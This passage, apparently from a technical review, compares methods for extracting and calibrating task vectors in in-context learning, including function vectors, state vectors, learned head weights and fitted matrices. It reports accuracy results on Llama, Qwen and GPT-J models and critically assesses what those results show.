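Sorting the results by dummy query would distinguish the two explanations. If vectors from upper-case dummy queries work on upper-case queries and fail on lower-case ones, the model has fixed a direction before the layer where the experimenter reads the vector. The failure would then come from the split that Hendel and colleagues proposed, in which the lower layers compute the task without using the query, and it would be little evidence about rank.

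### Several vectors in one prompt

If one vector carries as much information as one demonstration, several vectors should carry more. Dong and colleagues extracted a separate vector for every arrow in a prompt, each from its own set of ten demonstrations, and used these vectors to replace the states at all the arrows instead of only the last one. These are the results on bijection tasks in Llama-13B, in percent.

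| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | One vector | A vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

The extra vectors raise accuracy by 1.3 to 2.1 points, about the size of the standard deviations. In the last row, four extra vectors drawn from forty further demonstrations add 2.1 points, while adding a fourth ordinary demonstration to a prompt without vectors adds 5.0. If each vector were worth a full demonstration, the gain should be larger. On translation, the extra vectors slightly lower accuracy in three of the four settings.

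### Transformers trained from scratch

A model can also learn in context without forming a task vector. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on three families of tasks so that they could control all the training data. The tasks were linear regression, regression on the sine of a linear function, and computing $(ax + b) \bmod 1000$ on whole numbers, with $a$ and $b$ taken from small sets.

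In the format that Hendel and colleagues used, with an extra token (the arrow) between each input and its output, the models showed no sign of a task vector. Vectors appeared only when inputs and outputs followed one another directly and the prompt began with a special token $z$. The experimenters read the hidden state at an output and inserted it at $z$ in a prompt containing only $z$ and a query. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that pretrained models use the arrow's meaning as an anchor for summarising the task, while in a network trained from scratch the arrow is an empty placeholder. This explanation fits poorly with Dong and colleagues' linear model, where blends form at the arrows because of the training objective, not the arrow's meaning. But the architectures differ, so it isn't a direct contradiction.

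On linear regression with six-dimensional inputs, a three-layer model with an inserted vector had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The model did somewhat better when the examples were in its prompt. Each output attends to itself and to the previous output, and each new input attends mainly to the output before it. This pattern suggests that the model updates its summary as it processes the prompt.

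The vectors were clearest in fairly shallow models, at about the point where more examples stop reducing the error. With more examples than that, they became less distinct, apparently because the information spread over more of the context. In deeper models it also spread over several layers. In an eight-layer model, an inserted vector did hardly better than guessing, although the model learned well in context. Each hidden state has 64 numbers and the rule has only six, so limited capacity can't explain this. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that a deep model can compute the least-squares solution in one pass and so depends less on earlier summaries.

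They describe the vectors as weak and mixed with information about particular inputs. To get cleaner ones, they added a second term to the training loss:

$$\sum_i\Big[\,\ell\big(M(P_i),\,f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M([z,x_{\text{test}}];\tau_i),\,f(x_{\text{test}})\big)\Big].$$

Here $M$ is the model, $f$ is the task, and $P_i$ is a prompt with $i$ examples and the next input. The first loss is the usual one. The second is computed after inserting $\tau_i$, the hidden state after example $i$ at a layer chosen in advance, into a prompt with an unrelated query. To reduce this second loss, the model must store the rule in $\tau_i$ in a form that works for other queries.

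Eight-layer models trained with the extra loss did nearly as well with the vector as with the examples, as long as the chosen layer was in the middle or near the end. Their ordinary in-context learning stayed about as accurate as before. Models trained this way also did better on some unfamiliar prompts. They adapted much better when the rule in the arithmetic task changed partway through the prompt, but linear regression models tested with squared inputs improved only slightly.

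So training may or may not produce a reusable vector. The eight-layer models are also a reason to be cautious about the gradient descent account. Transformers behave most like gradient descent on regression, yet these models did regression without storing trained parameters in any single place from which an experimenter could reuse them.

### Calibrating the strength of a vector

Yang, Lin and colleagues changed the model so that its vectors would work better. Other researchers keep the model fixed and optimize the vector, or how they insert it, for an explicit objective. The state vector's averaging and momentum have no such objective.

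Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, run each demonstration through the model separately. In every layer they record the attention output and the feed-forward output at the last token, and average both over the demonstrations to get $\bar a_\ell$ and $\bar m_\ell$. The result doesn't depend on the order of the demonstrations. When the model reads a query, each layer then mixes these averages into every token's hidden state:

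$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + (\lambda^a_\ell\,\bar a_\ell + \beta^a_\ell\,a_\ell) + (\lambda^m_\ell\,\bar m_\ell + \beta^m_\ell\,m_\ell).$$

The four coefficients per layer start at $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, and gradient descent adjusts them to make the demonstrations' labels more probable. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so there are 128 coefficients to train.

On nine text-classification datasets, Llama-2-7B averaged 58.1% with the query alone, 66.2% with a task vector, 75.1% with this method and 76.4% with the demonstrations in its prompt. The small gap between the last two averages is partly due to one dataset, Subj, where the model judges whether a sentence is subjective. It scored 73.8% there with the calibrated vectors and only 52.6% with demonstrations. Without Subj, the method trails ordinary in-context learning by about 4 points instead of 1.3.

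These results also come from 64 averaged vectors, two for each layer, rather than a single vector. The model receives them at every token of the query. When Li, Xu and colleagues inserted them only at the last token, accuracy fell to 66.8%, about the same as with a task vector.

Li, Xu and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when they computed the averages from wrongly labelled demonstrations, but the method stopped working when they trained the coefficients on random labels. The averages therefore seem to contain mainly information about the kind of text and the possible answers, as the identification account would predict, while the 128 coefficients depend on which input goes with which label. These coefficients are ordinary parameters trained by gradient descent, but the researchers trained them outside the forward pass.

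### Learning a weight for each attention head

Function vectors add the outputs of a few selected heads with equal weight. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, use all the heads and learn a weight for each one. The vector for layer $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\,\bar a_{\ell j},$$

where $\bar a_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ over prompts for the task. For word tasks they train the weights on prompts with shuffled answers, minimising the usual loss on the right answer. GPT-J has 448 of these weights. They call the result a Learnable Task Vector.

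With only the query in the prompt, GPT-J reaches the following averages over their 15 language tasks, calculated from the published scores.

| Vector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2% |
| Function vector | 24.5% |
| State vector, averaged over arrows | 25.2% |
| Task vector | 26.3% |
| Learned head weights | 41.2% |

Learning the weights took far more data than making a task vector, which needs one prompt plus some examples for choosing the layer. Saglam and colleagues prepared 10,000 samples per task and trained for about 120,000 steps, with 256 prompts per step. The experiment shows that the heads' outputs can be combined into much better vectors than the usual ones, but not that ten demonstrations are enough to find them.

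Saglam and colleagues also built a benchmark for regression, where shuffling the answers is unsuitable for disrupting in-context learning. They used GPT-2 models that could accept longer prompts than they had seen in training. Beyond the training length, the position codes are untrained and in-context learning breaks down. If a vector encodes the function, it should keep the predictions accurate there. Function vectors helped a little on linear functions. With 96 learned weights, the model came close to its accuracy at the training length on linear functions and small neural networks.

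The long prompt still contains the examples, so the model could be learning the function from them as usual while the vector only repairs the effect of the untrained positions. Inserting a vector computed for a different function would test this. If accuracy stayed high, the vector would not be carrying the function.

### Matching the full prompt

The Linear Task Vector of Kwon and colleagues, confusingly also abbreviated LTV, is the matrix that they fit by ridge regression to imitate the full prompt. It doesn't need labelled examples beyond the demonstrations. The regression minimises the squared distance between final hidden states instead of the divergence $d$ between predictions, because the distance has a direct solution. They prove that

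$$d \le C\,\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\lVert h_{\text{icl}} - h_{\text{tv}}\rVert^2}$$

for a constant $C$ that depends on the model, where $h_{\text{icl}}$ is the state with demonstrations and $h_{\text{tv}}$ the state with the vector. Making the states close therefore keeps the divergence small.

Kwon and colleagues compared the matrix with simpler and more complex ways to supply the missing difference in Llama-3.1-8B:

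| What the method adds to the final hidden state | Accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The same vector for every query | 55.7% | 0.694 |
| A matrix times the query's hidden state | 75.2% | 0.147 |
| A two-layer network applied to that state | 77.7% | 0.132 |

The fixed vector does worse than no vector, which gives 63.5%. Kwon and colleagues take this to confirm that the demonstrations' effect varies too much between queries for one vector to capture. That holds where they add the vector, after the final layer. There, a fixed vector $c$ changes the scores from $Uh$ to $Uh + Uc$, where $U$ is the output matrix, so it raises or lowers each label's score by the same amount for every query. A vector added in the middle of the model can have different effects on different queries, because the later layers process it together with the query. The ordinary task vector scores 70.8% in the same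 model.

The matrix doesn't need a very high rank either. Its rank can't exceed the number of queries used to fit it, and it reached 72.2% with only 64 queries. A limit of 64 is far above one but far below the 4,096 that the hidden state allows.

The table below compares the methods over eight classification datasets with up to thirty demonstrations, in percent.

| Model | Query alone | Task vector | State vector, averaged | Fitted matrix | Full prompt |
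|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 59.2 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 70.8 | 70.4 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 | 68.9 | 69.8 | 77.6 | 84.7 |

Kwon and colleagues highlight a 9.2-point improvement, which is the matrix's margin over the state vector in Llama-2-13B. In the other two models, the matrix beats the best extracted vector by 4.7 and 7.9 points.

Task vectors recover about two fifths of what the demonstrations add here, compared with roughly three quarters on the six main word tasks in Llama-2-7B. The scoring probably explains part of the difference. Kwon and colleagues let the model choose only among the dataset's labels, so a vector can't raise the score by conveying what sort of answer to give. On word tasks, where the model chooses from its whole vocabulary, conveying the sort of answer may be a large part of what a vector contributes.

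Averaging over arrows also gains very little in these comparisons, changing accuracy by less than a point in all three models. In Saglam and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, the averaged state vector does slightly worse than the task vector. Li, Liu and colleagues had reported much larger gains. These are not exact replications, because the tasks and prompts differ, and Kwon and colleagues describe adding the stored outputs to the model's own outputs, whereas the original method replaces the model's outputs with the stored ones. Still, the results suggest that the gains depend on the set-up. Methods that minimise a loss improve on extracted vectors more consistently, but they also use more data or insert much more than one vector.

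### Finding a negation and finding its scope

Most tests of task vectors use short answers that a word list could supply. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) uses tasks that depend on sentence structure. Given "I do not call customer service often", the model has to find either the negating word or its scope, the part of the sentence that it negates. The paper tests function vectors and task vectors from ten demonstrations on GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, counting only queries that the model answers correctly with the demonstrations in its prompt.

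The vectors recovered about 90% of those answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B when the task was to find the negating word. When the task was to find the negation's scope, they recovered 0% to 50%, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the answer format. Task vectors did better than function vectors on scope.

The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the success on negating words has a simpler explanation. The only negations in the sentences are "not", "no" and "n't", so a vector that only makes "not" more likely could answer many queries without finding the negation in the sentence. The task vectors also worked best in late layers, where a hidden state is more likely to contain the answer to the dummy query. Splitting the results by whether the dummy query and the real query have the same answer would show how much of the accuracy comes from reusing the dummy query's answer.

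Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the vectors may do badly on scope because the answer has several tokens or because the models have trouble with the concept, but neither explanation is fully convincing. The vectors also did badly when the model only had to name the last word of the scope. And the test leaves out queries that the model gets wrong with demonstrations, so the model had answered every tested query correctly at least once. It may have done so with a shortcut instead of understanding scope, since GPT-J's 56.9% on writing out the scope is about the same as a simple heuristic's 55.7%, but in that case the vector failed to transfer even the shortcut.

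### Longer answers, reasoning and newer models

When an answer is longer than one token, the task has to stay active after the first. Yanaka and Yamamoto add the function vector again at each token of the answer. The vector is the same at every step, so the model has to infer from the text how much of the answer it has already produced. Kwon and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only the first token of multi-token labels, as Li, Liu and colleagues did in their main experiments. Li, Xu and colleagues tested only classification, and say that extending their method to open-ended text or multi-step reasoning is not trivial.

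CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, comes closest to reasoning among these tests. GPT-J scored 10.2% there with the query alone. Function, state and task vectors raised this to between 21.7% and 23.0%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so these vectors may have conveyed little more than the answer format. Learned head weights reached 41.0%, so the heads' outputs contained more useful information than the usual ways of extracting a vector captured.

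The evidence from newer models mostly concerns classification. Kwon and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 69.7% with the query alone, 75.5% with a task vector, 76.0% with a state vector and 85.8% with the demonstrations. The vectors provided about the same share of the demonstrations' benefit as in older models. Kwon and colleagues also fitted their matrix in Qwen-2.5-72B, which scored 80.0% with the matrix, compared with 84.3% with demonstrations.

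An extended version of the method can transfer what it extracts from the 72-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model averaged 80.0% with this transfer, compared with 73.6% with its own fitted matrix. But its accuracy on question classification fell from 84.3% to 71.2%. The larger model was worse than the smaller one at learning that task from demonstrations, so its mistakes seem to have transferred too.
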